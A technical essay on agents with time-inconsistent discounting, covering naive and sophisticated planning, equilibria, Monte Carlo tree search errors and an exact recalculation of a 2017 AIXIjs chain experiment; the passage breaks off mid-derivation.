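### Three ways to act on changing preferences

An agent whose preferences will change can act in at least three ways:

- It can make a plan at the first step and follow it whatever it later prefers.
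- It can make a new plan at every step, on the assumption that it will stick to that plan. Economists call an agent that follows this mixed policy naive.
- It can predict how it will choose later and take the best action now in light of that. Economists call this agent sophisticated.

The procrastinating agent in the chain is naive. It knows everything about its environment, but it mispredicts its own later actions because it evaluates future choices with its present discount weights. The informed agent AIμ behaves this way if the designer changes only its discount, to an inconsistent one, because every maximisation in its search tree uses the weights of the step at which it is planning.

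An agent usually needs some way to bind itself to its first plan. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing they will be tempted in the evening. In the chain, a device that forced the hyperbolic agent to carry out its plan would raise the value of its future from 4.98 to 11.23, so a sophisticated agent with no other way to avoid procrastinating would give up more than 6 units of immediate reward for it. A naive agent would give up nothing for the device, because it expects to set out tomorrow anyway.

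### Later selves as other players

The sophisticated agent's problem is a game with a different player at each time step. The player at step k chooses only that step's action and wants to maximise the rewards weighted by the agent's discount at age k.

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with a short game. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and finish, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. The first player weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. The second weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

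Stopping is worth 2 × 4 = 8 to the first player. Continuing is worth 2 + 3 = 5 if the rewards are 1, 3, 0, and 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 if they are 1, 1, 3. The first player therefore prefers to continue and then wait at step 2. But the second player chooses at step 2, and for that player taking 3 immediately is worth 9, while waiting is worth 3 + 3 = 6.

| Agent | Rewards | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
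| Follows its first plan | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |

The naive agent continues, expecting 9, but gets 5. The sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choice, sees that continuing would lead to 5, and stops to take 8.

A policy that results from such reasoning is a subgame perfect equilibrium. At every step t and after every possible history, the player at step t cannot get a higher value by changing only the action at that step, if all later players keep to the policy. The condition covers histories that never occur, because players decide partly by considering what would happen if they acted differently.

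Working backwards requires a last step, which an agent that runs forever doesn't have. Lattimore and Hutter nevertheless prove that an equilibrium exists for every discount matrix, under the same conditions that guarantee an optimal policy at each age. They cut the environment off after finitely many steps, find an equilibrium by working backwards, and repeat this with later and later cut-offs. Since the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a single policy, matching it on more and more of the early choices. Rewards in the distant future matter less and less to each player, so this policy is also an equilibrium of the endless game. If the discount is time-consistent, all players want the same thing, and the three kinds of agent achieve the same value.

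### More than one equilibrium

The game may have several equilibria with different rewards. In the example where waiting improves the reward, an agent with a horizon of two steps has exactly two equilibria. In one it would move up at every odd step, and in the other at every even step. The current player prefers to wait for the better reward if the next player would move up, but otherwise moves up itself because its own reward is the only one within its horizon. The agent collects 1/2 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second.

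The first player can choose the better equilibrium here because it moves first, but Lattimore and Hutter know of no general rule for choosing among equilibria. They consider this another reason to avoid inconsistent discounts.

The hyperbolic agent in the chain is in a similar position. If its next self would set out from S0, waiting is worth about 11.2 and setting out now is worth about 10.1, so it waits. If its next self would wait, setting out now is worth at least 10.0 and waiting for any later self to set out is worth at most 9.95, so it sets out. Once the agent has left S0, every self prefers to continue.

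Each self in S0 therefore sets out exactly when the next one would not. If actions can depend only on age and state, this leaves two equilibria, with the agent setting out at odd ages in one and at even ages in the other. A trip takes six steps, an even number, so the agent always returns to S0 at an age when it sets out again. In both equilibria, it takes at most one small reward and then advances forever, so foresight alone ends the procrastination, without any device to bind the agent.

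With this fix, the agent loses its stationary policy, because no rule that always gives the same action in S0 can be an equilibrium. If every later self would set out from S0, the current self prefers to wait, and if every later self would wait, it prefers to set out. A random rule can be an equilibrium. If the agent sets out from S0 with a probability of about one half on each visit, setting out and waiting are both worth about 10.0 to the current self, so it has no reason to deviate.

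*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that such random equilibria exist for general discount functions in MDPs with finitely many states, given some technical conditions. An equilibrium with one fixed action per state may not exist. This doesn't conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because the equilibria in that theorem can depend on the agent's age and history. Under geometric discounting an agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always at least as good.

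An equilibrium can also be hard to find. One natural method is to start with any policy and repeatedly replace it with the best response to it. In the chain, the best response to always setting out is to wait, and the best response to always waiting is to set out, so the method alternates between the two forever. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, found the same kind of two-step cycle in a two-state example, even though it included a bonus for random behaviour and had only one equilibrium. They prove that the method converges if the agent discounts the future strongly enough.

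Lattimore and Hutter also show that a sophisticated agent may behave in a way that no single list of discount weights could explain. Suppose chance decides whether the agent plays the short game above or a version in which the tempting reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. In the changed version, the second player prefers to wait for the last reward, so the first player can safely go on and get its 9. The agent now chooses 1, 1, 3 over 4, but in the original game it chose the opposite. An agent that maximised a weighted sum would rank these two sequences the same way in both versions. An observer who tried to infer this agent's discount from its choices, as Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues do for geometric agents, would therefore find no weights that fit.

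### When foresight makes things worse

Sophistication helps in the chain but does harm in other environments. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin traced the difference to whether an activity's cost or its reward is immediate. They use a simpler discount than the hyperbolic one. It gives the present step extra weight, which economists call present bias, and counts all later steps equally.

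*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) includes an example that is adapted here, with numbers chosen to fit the paper's conditions. Someone has to write a report, which takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, and they feel immediate effort twice as strongly as later effort. On Thursday, a naive person compares 2 for working now with 1.5 for working on Friday, and waits. On Friday, they compare 3 with 2.25 and wait until Saturday. A sophisticated person foresees this on Thursday, compares 2 with 2.25, and writes the report that day.

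With rewards, the result can be the reverse. Suppose someone can collect a single prize, worth 4 on day 1, 7 on day 2, 12 on day 3 or 20 on day 4, and immediate prizes again count double. Anyone who has waited until day 3 takes the 12, because it counts as 24 and waiting would bring only 20. The naive person doesn't foresee this, so they pass up the prizes on days 1 and 2 expecting to get 20, and end up with 12. The sophisticated person knows that waiting past day 2 will bring only 12, so they would take the 7 on day 2, when it counts as 14. On day 1 they foresee this too, so they take the 4, which counts as 8, rather than wait for the 7.

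Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these patterns hold in general. If the present counts b times as much as the future, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the lowest possible, while a naive agent's can exceed the lowest by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the task. When the task is to collect rewards, the naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the maximum, but the sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share.

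The source of the inconsistency also matters. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) studies a controller that keeps changing its target to match its current position. In its worked example, the sophisticated strategy performs better than the naive one however strong the penalty for missing the target, and the gap widens as the penalty grows.

### A discount factor that changes with time

A hyperbolic agent applies the same uneven weights at every age. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan and colleagues study an agent that discounts geometrically at every age but by a factor that changes with age.

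In one example, the agent chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its discount factor has dropped to 0.75. The rewards are now two and three steps away, worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it prefers the 100.

This agent applies today's discount factor to the whole future, even if it knows that the factor will change, whereas a power discounter's plans already allow for its growing patience.

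In the chain, suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.4 at age 1 and 0.25 afterwards. With a factor of 0.4 it is best to set out from S0, but once the factor drops to 0.25 it is best to turn back from S1. A naive agent therefore sets out and turns back one step later, losing a small reward for nothing. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would turn back, so it stays in S0.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists here but gives no procedure for finding one. Gan and colleagues give a procedure for discount factors that approach a limit. As in the chain, the best policy changes only at finitely many thresholds. If the limit isn't one of these thresholds, all the factors from some step T onwards lie between the same two thresholds, so all later selves can use the same policy. The procedure fixes that policy from T onwards, then works backwards to the first step.

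They prove that deciding whether any equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if the discount factor is constant up to step T and zero afterwards. Writing down a T of one billion takes only ten digits, but an algorithm may have to work back through all billion steps. If the factor stays constant forever, an agent can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time. An approximate equilibrium, in which no self could gain more than a small amount by deviating, exists even if the limit lies exactly on a threshold.

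### Irrational agents and real people

There is a strong case for calling the procrastinating agent irrational. When an agent's preferences differ between ages, it is hard to say what is good for it, because helping one self may harm another. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, discuss two standards for such cases. One ignores the extra weight on the present, and the other is whether every self would be better off under a different policy. Procrastinating in the chain fails both. It earns 4 per step instead of an average of about 167, and each self values its future at 4.98, when that value would have been at least 10.0 if all selves had advanced.

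One defence of the agent is that every self chooses the plan that is best by its own weights, which the theory of rational choice doesn't prescribe. Lattimore and Hutter accept that inconsistent behaviour can be a rational consequence of discounting. They call it irrational for an agent to know that its preferences will change and act as if they won't. On this view, the naive agent's fault is its false belief about itself. That seems right for the chain, where correcting the belief is enough to end the procrastination. It doesn't excuse inconsistency in general, since the sophisticated person in the prize example has no false beliefs and still settles for 4 out of a possible 20.

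Evidence suggests that people don't discount geometrically. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that someone who discounts geometrically and cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow would give a day one year away only 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026 times the weight of today. Nobody cares about today nearly 40 times as much as about a day next year, so geometric discounting can't account for even this mild impatience. People also pay to restrict their own later choices, for example with savings clubs, which suggests that they expect their preferences to change.

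Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard choices between payments of money at different dates as a poor test, because a person who can save or borrow should take the payment with the higher present value and decide separately when to spend it. They point to an experiment that compared money with unpleasant work and found present bias only for the work. They also warn that people restrict themselves for reasons other than guarding against temptation. Someone who buys snacks in small packets, for example, may wrongly expect not to want many.

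The hyperbolic formula has less support than the general idea. O'Donoghue and Rabin think nearly all of the effect is a bias towards the present, which the simpler discount with extra weight on the present captures better. They admit that few studies compare the two formulas directly. If they are right, people should seem almost consistent when both options lie in the future, and some experiments have found this.

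People who appear to change their minds may also be learning. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) describes a person who revises their discount factors in light of past experience. In its simulations, a person who doesn't revise them stays close to the original spending plan. An informed agent in a deterministic chain has no such experience to draw on, so its procrastination shows that a hyperbolic discount alone can cause this behaviour, but not how often it is the cause when people procrastinate.

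## How tree search approximates the informed agent

Using AIμ to study discounting assumes that the agent's planner finds the best action. Knowing the environment doesn't guarantee this, just as knowing how the faces of a Rubik's cube turn doesn't tell you which moves solve it. AIμ still has to search for a good plan, and if the search makes mistakes, the agent may look more impatient than its discount makes it.

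### What a computer can work out when it knows μ

Leike and Hutter (2015) asked in *On the Computability of AIXI* whether any program could follow AIμ's policy, given unlimited time. They call a policy computable if a program always stops with the right action, and limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though nobody may be able to tell when it has settled.

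The result for AIμ assumes that μ never stops producing percepts and that a program can calculate the discount weights. An exactly optimal policy is then limit computable, and for any tolerance ε above zero, some computable policy always has a value within ε of the best. This holds for any discount function with a finite sum, including geometric and power discounting.

The program finds a nearly optimal action by searching only as far as the effective horizon, beyond which less than ε/2 of the discount weight remains. This makes the expectimax calculation finite.

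Exact optimality is harder to compute because actions can tie in value. Suppose a program calculates the values of two actions to more and more decimal places. If the values are 0.7312 and 0.7315, four places are enough to tell them apart. If they are exactly equal, the program never finds a difference but can't rule out one further on, so it will run forever if it must tell the values apart or prove them equal before choosing. It can instead choose the first action provisionally and switch only if the second turns out to be better. This choice is eventually right in every case, which is why the optimal policy is limit computable. A tolerance of ε removes the problem, because either of two actions with nearly equal values will do.

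AIXI isn't computable, and the best Leike and Hutter obtain is a nearly optimal version that is limit computable. So knowing μ makes planning easier in principle, but a computable policy can still take far too long to compute. Under power discounting with β = 1.01, half of a new agent's discount weight lies more than about 10³⁰ steps ahead. In practice, a planner has to stop much earlier, and in most environments it can examine only a sample of the possible futures.

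### The ρUCT algorithm

*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, a tree search for MDPs that treats each choice in the tree as a choice between slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) extended UCT to environments without observable states. This version, ρUCT, uses histories in place of states and needs only a model ρ that can produce a percept for any history and action.

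The search tree has two kinds of node. At a decision node the agent chooses an action, and at a chance node the model supplies a percept. They correspond to the maximum and the average in expectimax. The search starts with a single decision node for the actual history and repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the top, the search chooses an action at each decision node and samples a percept from ρ at each chance node, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
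2. **Expansion.** It adds a new node there.
3. **Playout.** It continues from the new node with random actions, sampling percepts from ρ, until it is m steps from the top.
4. **Backup.** It goes back up the path and updates the average reward at every node it passed through.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the top. During selection, the search first tries any action it has not yet tried at that node. After that, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

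V̂(ha) / ( m · (r_max − r_min) ) + C · √( ln T(h) / T(ha) )

Here h is the history at the node, and ha is that history followed by action a. V̂(ha) is the average total reward from the node onward, over all samples that took action a there. T(h) is the number of times the search has visited the node, and T(ha) is the number of times it has chosen a there. There are m steps left to search, and possible rewards range from r_min to r_max. Dividing by m · (r_max − r_min) keeps the first term within a range of width 1.

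The second term is the exploration bonus. It is large for actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks as the search tries them more often. The constant C sets the size of the bonus. A low C produces a deep, narrow tree, and a high C produces a short, bushy one.

Veness and colleagues add up rewards without discounting but note that the method can be adapted for discounting. The natural way is to multiply each reward by its discount weight before adding it.

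In their own agent, ρ is a learned mixture of models. To plan for AIμ, the designer replaces ρ with μ and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. The agent no longer has to simulate how its beliefs would change along each imagined future. Planning also takes less computation, because Aslanides and colleagues show that the worst-case computation for planning with a mixture is proportional to the number of candidate environments, and with μ there is only one. If μ is deterministic, every chance node has only one percept below it.

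### Convergence and its limits

According to Veness and colleagues, with enough samples the averages converge to the true expectimax values, and the chance of choosing a worse action goes to zero. They rely on a proof for UCT that Shah found to be incomplete in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019). The gap comes from the logarithm in the bonus, and Shah proves convergence when a power of the number of visits replaces it. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), results of this kind first covered deterministic MDPs, and Cömer and colleagues extended them to stochastic ones in 2025.

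Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies an environment that resembles the chain. At each of D steps, the agent can leave with a reward or continue. The first exit gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, each later exit gives a little less, and only an agent that continues to the end receives 1. At every step, the exit looks better than anything the search has found further on, so the search has to visit each step exponentially more often than the next. With D = 16, UCT needs at least e^(e²⁵) samples to reach the end for the first time, whereas exhaustive search would need to try at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 action sequences.

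The six-state chain is much easier because its large reward is 250 times the small one. But every step offers the same kind of temptation, so the search's behavior before it converges matters.

### How random playouts favour the small reward

From S0, six random actions complete the chain with probability 1/64. A random ten-step playout can start the chain later, but it still reaches the large reward with probability only 3/64. The first averages in the tree come from such playouts, so they mostly reflect the returns of an agent that acts at random.

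This has a measurable effect on apparent patience. Suppose a geometric agent in S0 compares its two actions by assuming that it will act randomly for the nine steps after the first. If it advances first, it has a 1/32 chance of completing the chain at once, with the reward five steps away. If it takes the small reward first, it gets 4 and has a 1/64 chance of completing the chain one step later. All its other prospects are the same either way, so advancing looks better if

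1,000 · ( g⁵/32 − g⁶/64 ) > 4.

Random playouts favor setting out, on average, only when g is above about 0.73, whereas an exact planner sets out whenever g is above 0.363. An agent with g = 0.6 should therefore set out, but random playouts would on average favor staying.

The error disappears as the tree grows, because the search then chooses good actions at more of the later steps. The playout policy makes no difference in the limit, but it still matters with a finite number of samples because each average includes the poor early samples.

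### The exploration constant

Aslanides tested the informed agent in this chain with 600 samples per decision and a search depth of six steps, changing only C. At C = 0.01 the agent took the small reward. At 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 it behaved optimally, and at 1, 5 and 10 it reached the large reward, but not reliably. Because the environment and the agent's knowledge of it stayed the same, an observer who ignored the planner might have thought the agents had different discounts.

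Converting the bonus into units of reward helps explain this pattern. In this test, m · (r_max − r_min) is 6 × 1,000 = 6,000. If the search has split its 600 samples equally between the two actions at the top of the tree, each action's bonus is 6,000 · C · √(ln 600 / 300), or about 876 · C.

| C | Bonus in units of reward | Behaviour Aslanides found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | takes the small reward |
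| 0.05 | 44 | optimal |
| 0.5 | 438 | optimal |
| 1 | 876 | reaches the large reward unreliably |
| 10 | 8,760 | reaches the large reward unreliably |

Six small rewards add up to 24. A bonus of 9 is too small to keep the search on a path that so far seems to yield less than 24. A bonus of 44 or 438 can keep it there until it finds the reward of 1,000, which then outweighs the bonus. When the bonus is near or above 1,000, the search keeps sampling bad actions even after it has found the good ones, and these samples lower the averages.

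The best range for C depends on the discount. From S0 the large reward is worth 590 at g = 0.9 but only 31 at g = 0.5. With C = 0.1, the bonus is worth 88, far below 590 but well above 31. Lowering g from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing C therefore makes the agent less patient and also makes its planning worse. An exact planner would still leave S0 for the large reward at g = 0.5, so if the agent stays there, the cause is an error in the search.

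More samples help, because the bonus shrinks as the search tries each action more often. With 60,000 samples instead of 600, the bonus at C = 0.1 would be worth about 11. Lamont and colleagues set C at 0.01 for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, but used 10,000 samples, which gave the search many more chances to find the large reward.

### The scale of the discount weights

Rescaling all the discount weights leaves the exact policy unchanged. In ρUCT, however, it rescales the estimated values but not the exploration bonus, so dividing all the weights by 10 has the same effect on action selection as multiplying C by 10. Aslanides makes this point about agents whose designer sets the maximum reward too high, and Orseau and Munos note that the algorithm is sensitive to the scale of rewards.

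Two ways of writing the same discount can therefore lead to different behaviour. Suppose g = 0.5 and C = 0.1, with 600 samples and a depth of six as before. If the weights are g^(t−k), which counts time from the present, the large reward is worth 31 whenever the agent is in S0. If they are gᵗ, which counts time from the start, every weight has fallen by a factor of 1,024 after ten steps. The large reward is then worth only 0.03, but the bonus is still worth 88, so the search samples the two actions almost equally.

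Power discounting always has this problem if the planner doesn't rescale the weights. With β = 1.01, the weight of the current reward falls by a factor of about 211 between age 1 and age 200. Lamont and colleagues noticed that the bonus would overwhelm the values, so they lowered C and took more samples for this discount. But one value of C can't suit every age, because a C that makes the search too narrow at first may make it too broad later. If the agent's behaviour changes with age, the cause could be its growing effective horizon or the declining scale of its weights. The designer can rule out the second cause by dividing all the weights by the current reward's weight at each step.

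To save time, a planner can reuse the part of the search tree that follows from the action and percept that occurred. Aslanides describes an implementation that does this whenever the agent learned nothing from the last percept, which should always be the case for the informed agent. Under hyperbolic discounting, the averages in that part of the tree were computed with the previous step's discount weights, so they bias the agent towards its earlier plan and could hide a change of preference that an exact planner would show.

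Random sampling can cause the opposite error. An agent with a consistent discount may depart from its recorded plan when two actions have nearly equal values.

The rule for choosing an action once the search ends also matters. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that UCT never had a properly specified one. Some applications choose the action with the highest average return, as ρUCT does, while others include the exploration bonus. Including the bonus would let C influence the agent's action directly.

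### The search depth as a discount

A planner that looks m steps ahead combines the designer's discount with a moving horizon, which can make the agent much more short-sighted than the designer intended. With g = 0.99, for example, the first six steps carry only 5.9% of the total weight. Aslanides and colleagues used this combination in their gridworld experiments, and they warn that feasible search depths often produce short-sighted agents.

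In the chain, a search cut-off can produce the same policy as impatience. If an agent searches only five steps ahead, its search doesn't reach the large reward from S0, so it takes the small one even if it doesn't discount at all. From S1 the search does reach the large reward, so the agent advances. An exact planner with no cut-off has the same policy if its discount factor is between 0.272 and 0.363.

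A deeper search isn't always better. An undiscounted agent that looks six steps ahead sets out from S0. At ten steps, it faces the same kind of tie as the agent with a seven-step moving horizon, because it can start the trip up to four steps later without losing any reward. At twelve steps, it can complete two trips, but only if it sets out at once. Any g slightly below 1 also breaks the tie in favour of setting out.

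Even then, the agent never carries out the end of its plan. At g = 0.9 and a depth of ten steps, the best plan from S0 is to complete the chain and then take four small rewards, because too few steps remain to complete the chain again. When the agent returns to S0, it plans ten steps ahead from there and starts the chain again.

*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains why a sophisticated agent with a moving horizon can't avoid this by predicting its later choices. To predict tomorrow's choice, the agent would have to look as far as tomorrow's horizon, then as far as the next day's, and so on without end, so it might as well have used the longer horizon from the start.

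### Exact methods for small environments

For geometric discounting, value iteration avoids both sampling and a fixed search depth. It keeps one estimated value for each state and repeatedly updates them all:

V_new(s) = max over a of ( R(s, a) + g · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V_old(s′) )

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by g. In the chain, a round takes 12 small calculations, one for each pair of state and action. At g = 0.9 no state is worth more than about 2,134, so if all estimates start at zero, 73 rounds reduce the error to less than 1.

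Aslanides implemented value iteration as well as ρUCT, but notes that value iteration depends on a finite MDP and a geometric discount. Under power discounting, one value per state isn't enough, because the value also depends on the agent's age.

Exact planning works with any discount if the plan has a fixed length. At a given age, the weights of the next ten rewards are fixed, so the planner can start with the last step and work backwards, finding the best action for each combination of state and number of steps ahead. The chain has at most 6 × 10 = 60 such combinations, each with two actions. The planner repeats the calculation at each new age with that age's weights. This reproduces the naive agent exactly, whether or not its discount is consistent.

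A still simpler method is to try every sequence of actions. In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions fixes all the rewards, and there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten actions. Only 48 of them reach the large reward. Adding up the rewards for all 1,024 takes 10,240 steps. In the chain, ρUCT with the settings above takes 100,000 steps (10,000 samples of ten steps each), about ten times as many, and can still get the answer wrong.

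Lamont and colleagues say that enumerating the whole tree is generally not feasible, which is true of larger problems. They used ρUCT because it was the default in their software. Each step doubles the number of action sequences, so a 30-step plan would have about a billion, while working backwards from the last step would need only 180 combinations. In a random environment, a fixed sequence isn't enough because the best action may depend on what happens along the way. Working backwards still gives the exact answer there if the agent can observe the state and there aren't too many states.

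Enumeration can also separate the search's sampling errors from those caused by the depth cut-off. If ρUCT and enumeration disagree at the same depth and with the same weights, the difference comes from sampling. The cut-off is responsible for any difference between enumeration's answers at depths of seven and ten.

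## The 2017 experiment and an exact check of its results

Lamont and colleagues ran the informed agent in the chain environment under geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting. They concluded that it behaved as theory predicts, provided the tree search had suitable settings. The chain is small enough to check this conclusion by exact calculation. An exact planner also becomes far-sighted, procrastinates or grows more patient with age, but at parameter values very different from those they published.

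### AIXIjs and the set-up

AIXIjs began in 2016 as Aslanides's master's project at the Australian National University, under the supervision of Leike and Hutter. It is about 6,000 lines of JavaScript and runs entirely in a web browser. A user picks a demonstration, sets the parameters of the agent and the environment, and watches a replay next to a plot of the average reward. The agents include Bayesian learners, agents that seek information instead of reward, and a standard Q-learner, which estimates the value of actions without a model of its environment. Sean Lamont wrote many of the visualisations, and for the 2017 experiment he and his co-authors added support for arbitrary discount functions and a demonstration based on the chain.

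Aslanides had adapted the chain from an environment that Strens published in 2000, removing its randomness. He saw it as a model of a familiar problem, where a person must resist a small temptation at every step or lose all progress towards a larger goal. His example rewards were 5 and 100, while Lamont and colleagues used 4 and 1,000.

Each run lasted 200 steps. An agent that always took the small reward earned 792 in total, and one that always advanced earned 33,000. Both totals correspond to 198 moves, since 198 × 4 = 792 and a reward of 1,000 every six moves gives (198/6) × 1,000 = 33,000. Lamont and colleagues describe an initial reward of 0 followed by a reward of 4 at every later step, which would total 796, so the program seems to have left out one more step.

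They changed the search settings for power discounting, because its weights become very small as the agent ages:

| Search setting | Geometric and hyperbolic discounting | Power discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Search depth | 10 steps | 7 steps |
| Exploration constant C | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Samples per decision | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The power agent therefore differs from the other two in its planner as well as its discount. Comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of the discount, even though all three agents know the environment.

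### The test for inconsistent actions

When Lamont and colleagues read the agent's plan from the search tree, they write 0 for taking the small reward and 1 for advancing, so 000111 stands for three small rewards followed by three advances.

They compare each action only with the previous step's plan, because the far end of an older plan is unreliable. The search has few samples there, and the agent cannot see what lies just beyond the cut-off.

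Because of this precaution, the test can miss a real change of plan. The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 in the earlier example can have a reward of 0.7 at step 10 or 1 at step 11. At step 8 the two are worth 0.7/3 = 0.233 and 1/4 = 0.250, so the agent plans to wait. At step 9 they are worth 0.7/2 = 0.350 and 1/3 = 0.333, so it now plans to take the earlier reward. When it does so at step 10, its action agrees with the plan from step 9, and the test doesn't detect that the agent has abandoned the plan it held for the first eight steps. A count of zero therefore rules out only actions that depart from the plan made one step earlier.

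The test can also count an action wrongly, when sampling noise reverses the order of two nearly equal actions.

### The reported results

| Discount | Reported behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, g from 0.1 to 0.4 | always takes the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, g = 0.5 | changes between the two policies | not given | 0 |
| Geometric, g from 0.6 to 1.0 | always advances | 33,000 | 0 |
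| Hyperbolic, β = 1, κ = 1.8 | plans to set out at the next step, but never does | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, β = 1, other κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | always takes the small reward or always advances | 792 or 33,000 | 0 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | takes the small reward at first and later advances | 15,412 | 0 |

Lamont and colleagues varied g in steps of 0.1 and κ in steps of 0.2, and tried a single value of β for power discounting. They don't report how many times they repeated each run.

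At κ = 1.8 the agent planned 0111111000 at every step, which means taking one small reward, then following the whole chain, then taking three more small rewards. The plan ends in three zeros because only three steps remain before the search stops, too few for another trip along the chain. The agent never left S0, because each new plan again began with the small reward. The count of 200 inconsistent actions is one more than expected, because the first action has no earlier plan to compare it with.

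For about 100 steps, the power agent took only small rewards. It then alternated between trips along the chain and short stays in S0, and the stays became shorter until it was always advancing. On a poster about the experiment, Lamont and colleagues put the change at around step 100 and attribute it directly to the growing effective horizon.

Within 200 steps, only 15 large rewards and 103 small ones add up to the total of 15,412. The 15 trips took 90 moves, so the trips and the small rewards account for 193 steps. If the first stage lasted about 100 steps, the agent can have taken only a few small rewards in the second.

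The result at g = 0.5 is harder to interpret. An agent that switches between policies from one step to the next should sometimes depart from its last plan, yet the test found no inconsistent action. The agent may have switched policies only between runs. Or the program may have kept part of the search tree from one step to the next, as Aslanides's planner does when the agent has learned nothing, which would have made the agent more likely to follow its last plan.

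### Two opposite accounts of κ

Lamont and colleagues published two versions of the experiment in 2017, which give conflicting results for the hyperbolic agent. In the full paper, they write that the agent always took the small reward when κ was 1.8 or less and always advanced when κ was higher. In the extended abstract for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, they write that it advanced when κ was below 1.8 and took the small reward when κ was 1.8 or more.

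Only the abstract's version fits the formula. The weight of a reward n steps away is 1/(1 + κn), so a larger κ makes the agent discount more steeply. The large reward is five steps away from S0, so its discounted value there is 1,000/6 ≈ 167 at κ = 1 and 1,000/16 = 62.5 at κ = 3. Raising κ therefore can't make an agent that discounts this way more willing to wait for the large reward.

The full paper is also inconsistent at κ = 1.8. It describes the procrastinating plan at that value but also includes 1.8 in the range where the plan was a row of zeros. A simple write-up error could explain both problems. The rest of this section uses the abstract's direction.

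### Six moves or seven

The published descriptions also leave some doubt about the length of the chain. Lamont and colleagues say that the large reward comes every six steps, but their formal rule has seven states, S0 to S6. The sixth advance earns the large reward and leads to S6, and a seventh, unrewarded move leads back to S0. They also say that the agent needed a search depth of at least seven to notice the large reward, but six should be enough if the reward takes six moves to reach. Similarly, Aslanides describes a circuit of N moves, but his formulas have N + 1 states.

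The results suggest that the loop has six moves. With a seven-move loop, an agent that always advanced could collect the large reward only 28 times in 200 steps, for a total of 28,000. The procrastinating plan also contains six advances, followed by small rewards.

The plans of the far-sighted geometric agent also support a six-move chain. Lamont and colleagues report that these plans varied between 1111100000 and 1111111111. An exact ten-step planner with a six-move chain chooses 1111100000 in S1, where it can finish the trip in five moves but then has only five steps left. It chooses 1111111111 in S2, where it can finish the trip in four moves and complete another in the remaining six. If the large reward took seven moves, some plans would have had only four advances before the zeros. The calculations below therefore assume six moves, with results for seven given for comparison.

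### Recalculating the geometric switch

The recalculation uses the published rewards, discount formulas and search depths, but replaces the tree search with exact planning. None of the resulting figures come from Lamont and colleagues.

With six moves, a geometric agent should leave S0 whenever g is above 0.363, as the earlier calculation for the chain showed. The ten-step cut-off doesn't change this threshold. If the large reward takes seven moves, it is worth 1,000g⁶ at the start, and the agent gives up seven small rewards to reach it. Setting out is then better when

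250 · g⁶ > 1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵ + g⁶,

which requires g to be above about 0.44.

| g | Set out now | One small reward, then set out | Small rewards throughout | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | small reward |
| 0.4 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 6.7 | small reward |
| 0.5 | 31.4 | 19.7 | 8.0 | changes between policies |
| 0.6 | 78.2 | 50.9 | 9.9 | advances |

The exact and reported results disagree at g = 0.4 and g = 0.5. At 0.5, setting out is worth about four times as much as staying, and 11.7 more than the next-best plan in the table. This contradicts Lamont and colleagues' suspicion that the two policies have nearly equal values there, so that small errors in the search could change the choice. A chain of seven moves would remove the disagreement at 0.4 but not at 0.5.

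The result at g = 1.0 also depends on both the discount and how the agent breaks a tie. Without discounting, a ten-step planner in S0 values setting out and waiting equally, as described earlier. To earn 33,000, the agent had to set out on all 33 occasions.

### Recalculating the hyperbolic switch

With β = 1, waiting one step before setting out has two effects. The agent gains a small reward now but loses one six steps from now, because it will still be finishing its trip. The net gain is

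4 · (1 − 1/(1 + 6κ)) = 24κ/(1 + 6κ).

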